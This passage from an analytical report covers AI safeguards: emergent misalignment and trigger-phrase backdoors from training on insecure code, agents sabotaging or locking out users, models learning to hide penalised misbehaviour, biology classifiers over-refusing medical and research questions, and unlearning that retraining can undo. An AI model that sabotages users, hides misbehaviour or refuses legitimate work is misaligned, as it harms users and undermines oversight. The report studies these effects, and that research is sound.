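| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

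The 20% rate is higher than the model's rate of misbehavior in general because the researchers chose questions that tended to bring out the effect. On a broader set of questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

In the security-class version, the code was just as flawed, but the user had asked for it, and the misalignment almost disappeared. The misalignment seems to come much more from teaching the model to harm an unsuspecting user than from the insecure code itself. This supports hadad's warning that a willingness to sabotage users would spread beyond the cases its designers had in mind. If a developer rewarded agents for sabotaging suspicious users, the agents could well begin to sabotage users who had done nothing suspicious.

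The experiment supports Campos less directly. Refusal training shows an assistant openly declining a harmful request, which is almost the reverse of secretly supplying bad code. A model might learn from this training to be careful, or to see users as enemies, and the experiment does not show which. The trigger phrase does show that misalignment can be local, as Campos claims, because a tester who never used it would have found almost nothing wrong with the model. The effect also grew when the researchers asked for answers in a code-like format, which was closer to the model's training data.

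Penalising visible signs of misbehaviour can teach a model to hide it, which is a risk if a developer responds to the lockout by training agents never to lock a user out.

### Is it safe to remove a safeguard?

Campos's proposal could also have side effects. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna, Krishna and colleagues tested a similar change in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, to stop refusing requests in one area, either cybersecurity or a category labelled "safety". They then measured refusals in seven areas, including toxicity, bias, privacy, and medical and legal questions.

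The models refused less in the area the researchers had chosen, but they could also refuse less in others. Removing refusals on "safety" affected unrelated areas such as bias more than removing refusals on cybersecurity did. Areas tended to affect each other more if the model represented them similarly in its early layers. Adding a small set of examples of the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep restored most of the lost refusals in the other areas.

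A developer that trained a finished model to stop refusing cybersecurity requests might therefore weaken its refusals on other subjects too. The cybersecurity result is somewhat reassuring, because that change was the less disruptive of the two and the remedy appears simple. But each model had about seven billion parameters, probably far fewer than a leading commercial system, and a larger model may separate the subjects better or worse.

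Mushtaq and colleagues also use "misalignment" more broadly than Campos does. They count a model as less aligned if it refuses fewer harmful requests, whereas Campos worries about models that act against their users. Betley and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o trained to comply with some harmful requests. It accepted such requests far more often than the model trained on insecure code, but was seldom as hostile when answering ordinary questions. Removing refusals may therefore make a model more useful to criminals without making it more dangerous to its user.

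These problems arise from retraining the model, so they don't apply to the part of Campos's proposal that only switches off content filters.

### Three experiments

Campos proposes three studies and wants the results published. Researchers who don't work for AI developers could run one of them now. They would give a model tasks ranging from clearly unrelated to cybersecurity to closely related, and record how often it acts against the user or tries to gain power. Campos predicts that this rate will rise steeply as the tasks get close to cybersecurity.

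Such a rise could have a cause other than the safeguards. Text about hacking is full of intruders, lockouts and countermeasures, so a model might behave more aggressively around the subject even without refusal training. To test this, the researchers would need a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without the cyber refusals. If only the copy with refusals became more hostile near cybersecurity, Campos would have strong evidence that the refusals were the cause.

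The test would also have to be large. If an agent locks out its user once in 1,000 tasks, a researcher who runs 100 tasks has about a 10% chance of seeing a lockout. If the researcher ran 3,000 tasks without one, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one in 1,000.

Another study would separate the effect of filters from that of safeguards trained into the model. Developers would test models ranging from versions with reduced cyber safeguards to the public releases, each with filters from none to the strictest. Campos weakly suspects that filters alone could make agents paranoid, because a filter that fires ends the running copy of the agent. But a filter doesn't change the model itself, so it could affect an agent's behaviour only if the developer trained the model with the filter running, or if the agent knew about the filter, perhaps because it had just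 seen another agent stop. Anthropic could already test the filters using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same model with different safeguards.

The remaining study would measure what share of serious cyberattacks already involve the leading closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic would each search their records for recent attacks that used their models, and each could double its own share to estimate the combined share. If that exceeded 50%, Campos would consider removing the cyber safeguards built into the models "a no-brainer".

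Doubling is crude because attackers may strongly prefer one company's models, and the companies could add their figures together instead. The larger problem is that the 50% threshold is based only on attacks that happened. Suppose 60 of 100 serious attacks used closed models, but safeguards prevented another 200 attacks by people who had no good substitute. Campos's rule would favour removing the safeguards, which could triple the number of attacks. Closed models' share could also be well below 50% even when safeguards are useless, if most attackers prefer open-weight models because they are cheaper.

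The companies would also need to estimate what share of the attackers they blocked gave up instead of switching to another system. That share is probably highest for the newest models, because the UK's AI Security Institute found that open-weight systems lag several months behind. Removing safeguards from older models would therefore be less risky.

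## Biology safeguards and the research and health questions they block

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, and narrowed the block two months later. Both were company decisions, and no known law or government order required them.

An attack with a dangerous virus may never happen, but a single one could kill millions of people. Cyberattacks, by contrast, happen every day, and a developer can search its records for them. Blocking biology questions does harm frequently, but the harm is usually small because a student whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer.

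Suppose a classifier blocks ten million harmless biology questions a year, at a cost of $1 each to the people who asked. If a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the classifier is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly probability of a pandemic by more than one in a million. But if blocking some of those questions also delays medical research, and the delay costs $1 billion, the reduction has to exceed about one in 10,000. Nobody can measure probabilities this small, but a developer can at least try to find out how much research its classifier is blocking.

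Research blocked by biology safeguards can be hard to tell apart from preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Similarly, the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

### What Fable 5 refused at launch

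For earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said it widened the block because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy. Models of Fable 5's class did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

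Anthropic preferred an overly broad block to holding the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier.

The most detailed independent measurement comes from Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. They tested the model after it returned from its withdrawal in June and before Anthropic revised the biology classifier. They counted refusals separately from wrong answers:

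| Test | Share Fable 5 refused | Fable 5's score on questions it answered | Opus 4.8's score on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 17.4% | 96.6% | 95.0% |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 20.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% |
| MedXpertQA (specialist exams, text only) | 12.4% | 66.1% | 52.7% |
| RareBench (diagnosing rare diseases) | 99.4% | Too few answers | 27.4% |

The other three models in the study, including GPT-5, refused at most 0.4% of the questions on these tests. Of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from the part of the exam on basic science, such as physiology and pharmacology, rather than on treating patients. Of the questions it answered, 45.1% came from the basic science part.

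In RareBench, the model receives a list of symptoms and has to suggest ten diagnoses. When Okonkwo and colleagues removed the clinical role from the prompt, Fable 5 still refused 90.7% of the cases it had refused before. It refused nearly all cases from a collection dominated by inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only about half of those from a collection with many autoimmune diseases in adults. The study attributes this breakdown to the original prompt, but the counts add up to the total refusals in the second run. The pattern is surprising either way, because a list of a sick child's symptoms has no obvious connection to weapons.

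When a false positive sends a MedQA question to Opus 4.8, the user loses very little, since Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have almost the same score in the table. The loss is probably larger on specialist questions, though the scores are not fully comparable because Fable 5's exclude the questions it refused.

However, Okonkwo and colleagues saw no fallback to Opus 4.8 on any of the 1,945 refused questions. They used Anthropic's API, through which other companies build its models into their software. Anthropic has tested Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests instead of passing them on, so a similar setting may explain the result. A hospital whose software uses such a setting would get no answer to refused questions.

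The study asked each question once, and exam questions are not a sample of what people ask. Other testers saw the same concentration in science. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. That is four times the figure Tech Jack Solutions gave for the same firm's tests.

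### The August revision

Anthropic revised the classifier on 7 August by rewriting its *constitution*, the written rules for what to block and what to allow. For each rule, a language model writes many example requests, some that the classifier should block and some that it should allow. A developer then trains the classifier on these labelled examples.

The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open-weight classifier built this way, notes that a broad category such as cyber abuse contains both harmful and legitimate requests. A constitution therefore has to state which legitimate uses to protect, such as journalism or education. A developer that adds a rule allowing questions about a patient's lab results can generate thousands of harmless examples and teach the classifier to recognise them.

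For Fable 5, Anthropic described benign uses in more detail, asked internal and outside experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mainly helps people with everyday health questions, students, and doctors and nurses who want help with clinical tasks.

Professional scientists gained much less. The classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Blocked requests now go to Claude Opus 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, that model answers biology questions without a fallback of its own because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in this field.

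Anthropic did not publish the share of dangerous requests that the old and new classifiers miss. It says only that it verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content. If users sent 1,000 dangerous requests and the share caught fell from 99% to 95%, the number missed would rise from 10 to 50, but the 85% figure would stay the same. Without the miss rates, outsiders can't tell whether better rules reduced both missed requests and false positives, which Wiener would call a risk-superior change, or whether Anthropic accepted more risk of misuse in return for fewer false positives.

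The 85% reduction also covers Anthropic's products as a whole, so it may not apply to a particular group of users. If refusals on MedQA fell by the same proportion, they would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%. Okonkwo and colleagues could check this by repeating their test.

### Tests that count both kinds of error

Earlier safeguards also affected specialists more than ordinary users. Anthropic's 2025 classifiers barely increased refusals in real traffic, but an appendix to *Constitutional Classifiers* reports false positives on 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam, and on 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors without becoming easier to jailbreak, so the researchers attributed them to the classifier's limited understanding of chemistry. By contrast, Fable 5 had high refusal rates in 2026 because Anthropic chose to block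 almost the whole field.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to measure both kinds of error for 19 models in May 2026, before Fable 5's release. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions: one about an ordinary human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous germ such as the one that causes tuberculosis, and one about a toxin or a protein from a germ under the strictest controls. Refusal rates on these prompts ranged from under 1% to about 95%. A separate set of 15 prompts consisted of open requests for help with something harmful.

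Weidener and colleagues scored each model by subtracting its refusal rate on the ordinary proteins from its refusal rate on the most dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, although six models refused more often overall. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions of Opus and was no better at recognising the most dangerous proteins.

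This score treats every refusal in the dangerous group as correct, which is doubtful. One of those prompts asks for a protein that binds tightly to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein could be the start of an antidote. The 15 openly harmful prompts are a better test of whether a model refuses what it should. All four Anthropic models refused them every time. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only one attempt in 75.

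*BioFirewall* (2026) provides a simpler comparison, using genetic or protein sequences that were either toxins or harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. The difference on toxins could be due to chance, but Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences. Publishing the same two refusal rates for each version of Fable 5's classifier would let readers judge the August revision, and Anthropic could do so without revealing the test questions.

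### How much models help people who want to make a virus

The benefit of a biology safeguard depends on how much the model would have helped an attacker. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this for beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use only the internet, while the others could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

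Success meant completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

The trial leaves open whether the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

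Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days earlier. They also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI raises the chance of success in a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models were weakest at assembling DNA, where they often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

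Anthropic judges that Fable 5 could give a well-resourced attacker "significant uplift", meaning abilities that the attacker could not find anywhere else. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which says several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

Neither piece of evidence establishes how dangerous current models are. The trial used models about a year older than Fable 5, and its beginners often couldn't recognise a wrong answer that a trained virologist could. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and they warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

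Anthropic's judgement covers the right model and the more worrying attackers, but the company has published little evidence for it. The virus shell test took place on a computer, and Anthropic itself calls shell assembly the simplest viral trait to predict. Neither of its announcements describes an experiment comparing skilled scientists with and without the model. Anthropic also sells the model, so its claim that the model has extraordinary abilities is partly advertising, although the resulting block must have lost the company some customers.

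The safeguard's benefit is also limited because an attacker whom Fable 5 refuses to help can ask one of the models that almost never refused in RefusalBench. Those models may still give poor answers, so, as with cybersecurity, the safeguard matters most while Fable 5 can give help that they can't.

### Training for a safe partial answer

In 2025, OpenAI tried to avoid the choice between answering and refusing by training GPT-5 to give *safe completions*, which leave out dangerous details but answer as much of the question as the company's rules allow. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which is also company policy.

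The researchers illustrate the problem with a technical question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's older model o3 answered it in full, but refused when they asked for the same information in more suspicious wording. The model had learned to judge the user's apparent intention, which an attacker can easily disguise.

For safe completions, OpenAI changed what the model earns during training. One automatic grader gives each answer a score *s* for safety, from 0 to 1, and another gives it a score *h* for helpfulness. The reward is

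**r = h × s**

A dangerous answer with a safety score *s* of 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. Suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general explanation without instructions scores 1 and 0.6. The rewards are 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the explanation rather than refuse. An answer can also get a high helpfulness score *h* indirectly, by suggesting a safe alternative.

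The researchers trained two versions of a model that differed only in whether they learned to refuse or to give safe completions. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the safe-completion version was as safe as the refusal version and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. The researchers also compared GPT-5 with o3 and found that 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to these prompts were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This comparison is weaker evidence about the training method because the two models differ in many other ways.

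Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic graders. In a sample of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe completions and 87% of the other version's answers as safe. They found the safe completion more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other answer more helpful in 30%.

Part of the gain in helpfulness comes from the scoring scale, which gives a bare refusal one point and a refusal with some safety advice two, although neither answers the question. The method can also make a model less useful to an honest expert, such as a fireworks technician. GPT-5 declined to give figures for the pyrotechnic charge, even in the innocent wording that o3 had answered, and told the user to consult the manufacturer's data. An attacker could also ask for harmless-looking parts of a procedure separately and combine them, which the study did not test because it scored each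 answer on its own.

Partial answers also make side effects harder to count. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models often answered dual-use questions with caveats and left something out. An ordinary refusal rate does not capture these partial answers.

### Delayed research and access for scientists

Anthropic's rerouting of biology and chemistry questions was among the safeguards that drew a backlash from AI researchers when Fable 5 launched, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence explain that refusals are especially troublesome in automated research, where a model may have to run a chain of programs that predict a protein's structure, design a new version and test it in simulation. If the model refuses one step, the whole chain stops. They cite an experiment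 in which three of six leading models refused every protein-design task.

Fallback keeps the chain running, but a weaker model may do part of the work. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record which model produced each result and to repeat important analyses.

Anthropic has provided the best indication of what scientists may have lost. At Fable 5's launch, the company reported that its own protein designers had done parts of their work about ten times faster with Mythos 5, the same model without some of the safeguards. Nine of their 14 targets yielded strong drug candidates. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* later acknowledged that life-science research was still blocked in its most capable model. Outside scientists could use Opus 5, but Anthropic hasn't said how much of the speed-up that model provides. A serious delay is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified a drug,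 vaccine or study that the safeguards delayed, or counted the scientists who moved to another company's model.

Many biosecurity specialists would respond to the complaints by giving verified users more access rather than weakening safeguards for everyone. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose such a system in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats. Developers accept the principle. In 2025, Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after checking their organisation and its information security. OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers.

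Biologists' access came later than the safeguards. On 9 June, Anthropic promised to admit some biologists in the coming weeks, but on 7 August it was still saying that it was committed to developing access. By 1 September, it had set up an access programme with the US government, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. IntuitionLabs describes this programme as invite-only, and OpenAI limits its own to selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company offers its strongest model for life-science research to vetted organisations. Scientists at small or poorly funded laboratories may find it hard to qualify for any of these.

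Verified access suits biology better than cybersecurity because a drug project takes years and can usually wait several weeks for approval, while a company under attack can't wait two days. The exception is an outbreak of a new disease, when many laboratories would suddenly need help with virology. Developers could prepare by approving public health institutes and vaccine laboratories in advance.

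## Removing dangerous knowledge from a model

Fable 5's classifiers block questions about dangerous viruses, but the underlying model can still answer them. Unlearning changes the model itself, so that even a successful jailbreak yields nothing useful. Researchers first worked on unlearning mainly to delete personal data. No known law requires developers to remove dangerous knowledge from their models, and those who have tried it did so voluntarily.

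*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), and a test of whether it works. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing the most dangerous facts would help attackers, so the experts who wrote the questions asked about closely related knowledge, such as the components of a cyberweapon. They also favoured knowledge that is mainly useful for attack, because removing defensive knowledge would hurt legitimate users. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%.

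### How RMU works

A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called activations. Later layers use these to compute the answer. RMU retrains the model so that dangerous text produces activations that the later layers can't use.

The method needs a *forget set* of text about the unwanted knowledge and a *retain set* of other text. Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the test questions as the forget set for biology, and passages about hacking from the code-sharing site GitHub as the forget set for cybersecurity. They took the retain set from Wikipedia and kept an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.

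The first part of the training formula is the forget loss:

**L_forget = average over the forget set of ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²**

M_updated(t) is the activations that the model in training produces for token *t*, *u* is a random direction chosen once at the start, and *c* sets how far to push the activations in that direction. The squared double bars denote squared distance. As training reduces this distance, all the dangerous text ends up with nearly the same large, meaningless activations. Li and colleagues found that the size of the activations mattered more than their direction, because the later layers process unusually large ones poorly.

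With the forget loss alone, the model could satisfy the formula by treating all text this way, which would make it useless. The retain loss prevents that by penalising any change in the activations for harmless text:

**L_retain = average over the retain set of ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²**

M_frozen(t) is what the unchanged copy produces for the same token. Training minimises the weighted sum of the two:

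**L = L_forget + α · L_retain**

For Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, Li and colleagues set α to 1,200. Suppose a change to the parameters would reduce the forget loss by 40 but shift the activations for the Wikipedia text by a squared distance of 0.01. The penalty would be 1,200 × 0.01 = 12, so the change would lower the total loss. If the shift were 0.05, the penalty would be 60 and the change would raise the total loss.

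But the formula protects only what the retain set covers. If a student's question about how viruses enter cells resembles nothing in the Wikipedia sample, there is no penalty for changing its activations, however much they shift. They probably will shift, because the model represents the question much like the virology papers in the forget set. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that such methods disturb activations indiscriminately, even though different pieces of knowledge overlap inside the model. The forget loss also applies to every token of a paper, including sentences that could appear in any textbook.

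Li and colleagues collected harmless virology texts for the retain set but found that RMU worked better without them, because the similar material retaught the model what it had just unlearned.

### The results in 2024

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open-weight models. They checked what each model kept with the MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects:

| Test | Zephyr-7B before and after | Yi-34B before and after | Mixtral-8x7B before and after |
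|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7%, 31.2% | 75.3%, 30.7% | 74.8%, 34.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0%, 28.2% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1%, 57.1% | 72.6%, 70.6% | 68.2%, 67.1% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1%, 63.2% | 88.9%, 84.0% | 82.6%, 81.3% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4%, 25.9% | 57.2%, 22.3% | 50.0%, 34.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0%, 45.0% | 84.0%, 46.0% | 80.0%, 58.0% |

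Scores on the dangerous questions fell most of the way to chance, while the overall exam score fell by at most two points. But an average over 57 subjects can hide the near-total loss of one. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*). By that calculation, Zephyr's knowledge of the dangerous biology questions fell from 52% to 8%, and its knowledge of ordinary virology fell from 37% to 1%. RMU therefore removed the virology that a nursing student needs at least as thoroughly as the knowledge it targeted. It left college biology, which is less closely related to the forget set, nearly intact.

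Unlearning a harmless subject can also damage a model's knowledge of related subjects. When Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn law, its score on the legal exams fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, but its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell too, from 71.3% to 37.0%. Unlearning physics lowered its mathematics score much less.

Li and colleagues concluded that removing knowledge suits biology better than cybersecurity. A model can lose knowledge of the history of biological weapons programmes without becoming much worse at helping to develop vaccines, whereas most knowledge about hacking is also useful to defenders. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefit would outweigh the damage.

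These scores are now mainly of historical interest because later methods do better. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that the UUE method removed more of the dangerous knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Yi-34B-Chat than RMU did, and left them with slightly higher MMLU scores. That would be a risk-superior change in Wiener's sense if the models also kept their general knowledge of virology and computer security, which can't be determined from an average score.

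### Harmless uses of the same knowledge

A virology exam shows whether removing dangerous knowledge has damaged a model's knowledge of a neighbouring subject. A harder requirement is that the model refuse to use an idea for harm but still use it for good. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tested this with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up secrets). Each pair has one text that uses the concept harmfully and one that uses it harmlessly.

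They trained models on both halves and then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful half. Another language model judged how harmful the answers to harmful questions were, and how helpful the answers to harmless ones were. The separation score is the helpfulness minus the harmfulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results included:

| Training | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
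| Both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Both halves, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Both halves, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Harmless half plus refusals of harmful requests | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Harmless half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the harmful text less likely, left the model nearly harmless but also nearly useless. RMU balanced harmlessness and usefulness better, but still scored only half as well as the model that had never seen the harmful half of the text. About half of that gap came from harmful answers that remained, and the rest from helpful answers the model no longer gave.

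RMU did better on larger models, with its separation score rising from 0.26 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on a 32-billion-parameter one. But the concepts the methods handled badly varied from model to model. On Llama, all four methods did badly on automation, while on the smallest Qwen model, automation was among the best concepts for three of them. A developer therefore can't assume that side effects measured on one model will be the same on another.

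Kale and Harris left out biological weapons and other inherently malicious subjects, so their results apply to moderate harms such as fraud. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model could partly tell them apart by style. The paper says in one place that the scores average three runs and in another that each setting was run only once, so small differences between methods may be noise. Refusal training scored high, but nobody tried to jailbreak the refusal-trained model, so the score doesn't show whether refusal training is safer than unlearning.

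Unlearning can also damage abilities that have no connection with the forgotten subject. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared 12 methods and found that multiple-choice tests often miss this damage. They repeated part of the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B with RMU and negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability than the original model did:

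| Test after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP, multiple choice | 36% | 32% |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 72% | 76% |
| School mathematics, written answers | 0% | 90% |
| Following instructions | 14% | 45% |

The two models score about the same on the multiple-choice tests, but the NPO model couldn't solve a single school mathematics problem in writing. When Fan and colleagues asked an NPO-trained Llama model an open question about viruses, it kept repeating the same few characters. The RMU version wrote a sentence unrelated to the question.

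A doctor would notice such nonsense and ask elsewhere, but a program that asks the model a multiple-choice question might not notice, because the letter it receives would be a valid option but the wrong answer. This is a particular danger in automated research.

### Effects on truthfulness, privacy and fairness

RMU pushes a model's activations on dangerous text in a random direction, but a developer could instead choose a direction that represents a concept. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried this with close variants of RMU in *Beyond forgetting*. They found a direction that distinguished true answers from false ones, then used it in place of the random direction during unlearning.

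Pushing Zephyr-7B's activations on dangerous text towards truthfulness raised its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions from 39.0% to 44.9%. Removing the truthfulness component from the activations instead lowered accuracy to 26.1%, while using a random direction left it almost unchanged at 38.4%. The test questions have nothing to do with weapons, so the effect had spread well beyond the forgotten material. In a similar experiment with sentiment, unlearning with a direction that ran from negative to positive reduced the share of ordinary negative sentences that Zephyr recognised as negative from 82.5% to 43.9%.

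Dang and colleagues found the truthfulness direction using half of the questions from the collection they tested on, so the improvement may partly reflect the style of that test. The large changes appeared only when they chose a direction specifically to produce them. These results are better evidence that unlearning can change a model's character than that RMU normally does.

They also give a mathematical reason why a random direction should be safe. For a model whose activations are lists of 4,096 numbers, their formula gives a chance of less than three in a billion that a random direction overlaps with a given concept by more than 0.1, where 1 means identical. However, the proof assumes that all directions are equally likely. RMU as Li and colleagues published it draws every number in the list from between 0 and 1, so two of its random directions typically overlap by about 0.75. The proof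 therefore doesn't strictly cover that version, although the experiments show no sign of a problem.

The finding matters most when an outsider has to check a developer's work. The version of Zephyr that became more truthful scored 28.2% on the dangerous questions and 54.9% on MMLU, close to the 25.6% and 55.9% scored by the version with a random direction. An auditor who looked only at those two tests could not tell that the developer had also changed the model's truthfulness. Emergent misalignment also shows that narrow training can have wide effects, though it involves training on insecure code, which works quite differently from RMU.

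A safeguard against misuse can also affect privacy and fairness. In *From Defender to Devil?*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) built CrossRiskEval, a framework for measuring these effects. They examined 14 language models with 12 kinds of defence against safety, fairness or privacy risks, including RMU as a safety defence. For each defence, they measured how much the other risks changed and used a statistical test to classify the effect as conflicting, synergistic or neutral.

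Defences against one risk often affected other risks, but not always for the worse. Privacy defences had little effect on fairness or even improved it, while fairness defences made privacy leaks significantly worse. Safety defences could stop a model from answering direct questions about private or biased material but make indirect leaks more likely. For example, a model might refuse to give someone's address but still include it when completing a letter.

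Meng and colleagues trace these effects to neurons (individual numbers within the activations) that affect two risks in opposite directions, so changing such a neuron to reduce one risk would increase the other. In most cases these neurons' activity changed in line with the model's behaviour, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The direction of the side effects varied with the model, the task and the defence. A developer who makes a model unlearn dangerous biology should therefore measure privacy and bias afterwards, but has no reason to assume that they got worse.

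### When the knowledge comes back

Anyone who can train an unlearned model further may be able to restore what it lost. Li and colleagues removed cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B, then trained it again on the text they had made it forget, and its score recovered. RMU looked more resistant to jailbreaks than to retraining. An automated attack soon got the original Yi-34B to answer two dangerous questions, but it had produced only gibberish from the unlearned version when the researchers stopped it after more than seven hours. However, two questions are a small test, and someone who has downloaded a model could try to retrain it instead of jailbreaking it.

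In Fan and colleagues' test on Qwen2.5-14B, further training on dangerous material raised the RMU model's WMDP score from 32% to 79% and the NPO model's from 36% to 69%. They don't give the original model's score, so it is unclear whether the recovery was complete. Some unrelated training on school mathematics also raised the NPO model's score to 60%, but the RMU model's stayed at 32%. A company that adapted an NPO-trained model for a harmless purpose could therefore bring back dangerous knowledge without realizing it.

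This suggests that some of the knowledge remained in the model and that unlearning had mainly cut off access to it. The study's other measurements support this. After RMU, Llama-3-8B scored 27% on multiple-choice questions, barely above guessing, but 16% of its written answers still contained the right information, compared with 70% for the original model.

Some methods make the removed knowledge harder to recover. One of them, TAR, simulates tampering during training, and it withstood further training and jailbreaks better than plain RMU. But it also made the model noticeably worse at written tasks. In Graham and Wiener's terms, this moves the model along the tradeoff curve, with more protection against misuse and less value to honest users.

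Unlearning that looks successful may also lead a developer to drop other safeguards. Li and colleagues warn that relying on WMDP alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning". Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model and a classifier on the developer's servers stops 95 of them. Reassured by a low WMDP score, the developer publishes an unlearned version for anyone to download. If 20 of the 100 can restore the removed knowledge, 20 people get dangerous help instead of 5. The figures are invented, but they show how unlearning can increase the risk it targets, even if it stops most attackers, when it replaces a more effective safeguard. If the developer had kept the model on its own servers and used both unlearning and the classifier, fewer than five people would probably have succeeded.

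### Leaving the material out from the start

The model that did best in Kale and Harris' comparison was never trained on the harmful half of the data. Data filtering applies the same idea to a model's entire training. Kale and Harris tested this idea only in the last stage of training, since Llama had already been trained on a large part of the internet.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much further training on such text as models protected by existing post-training methods. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities, which is encouraging for most users but less so for virologists, whose work is closely related to the missing text.

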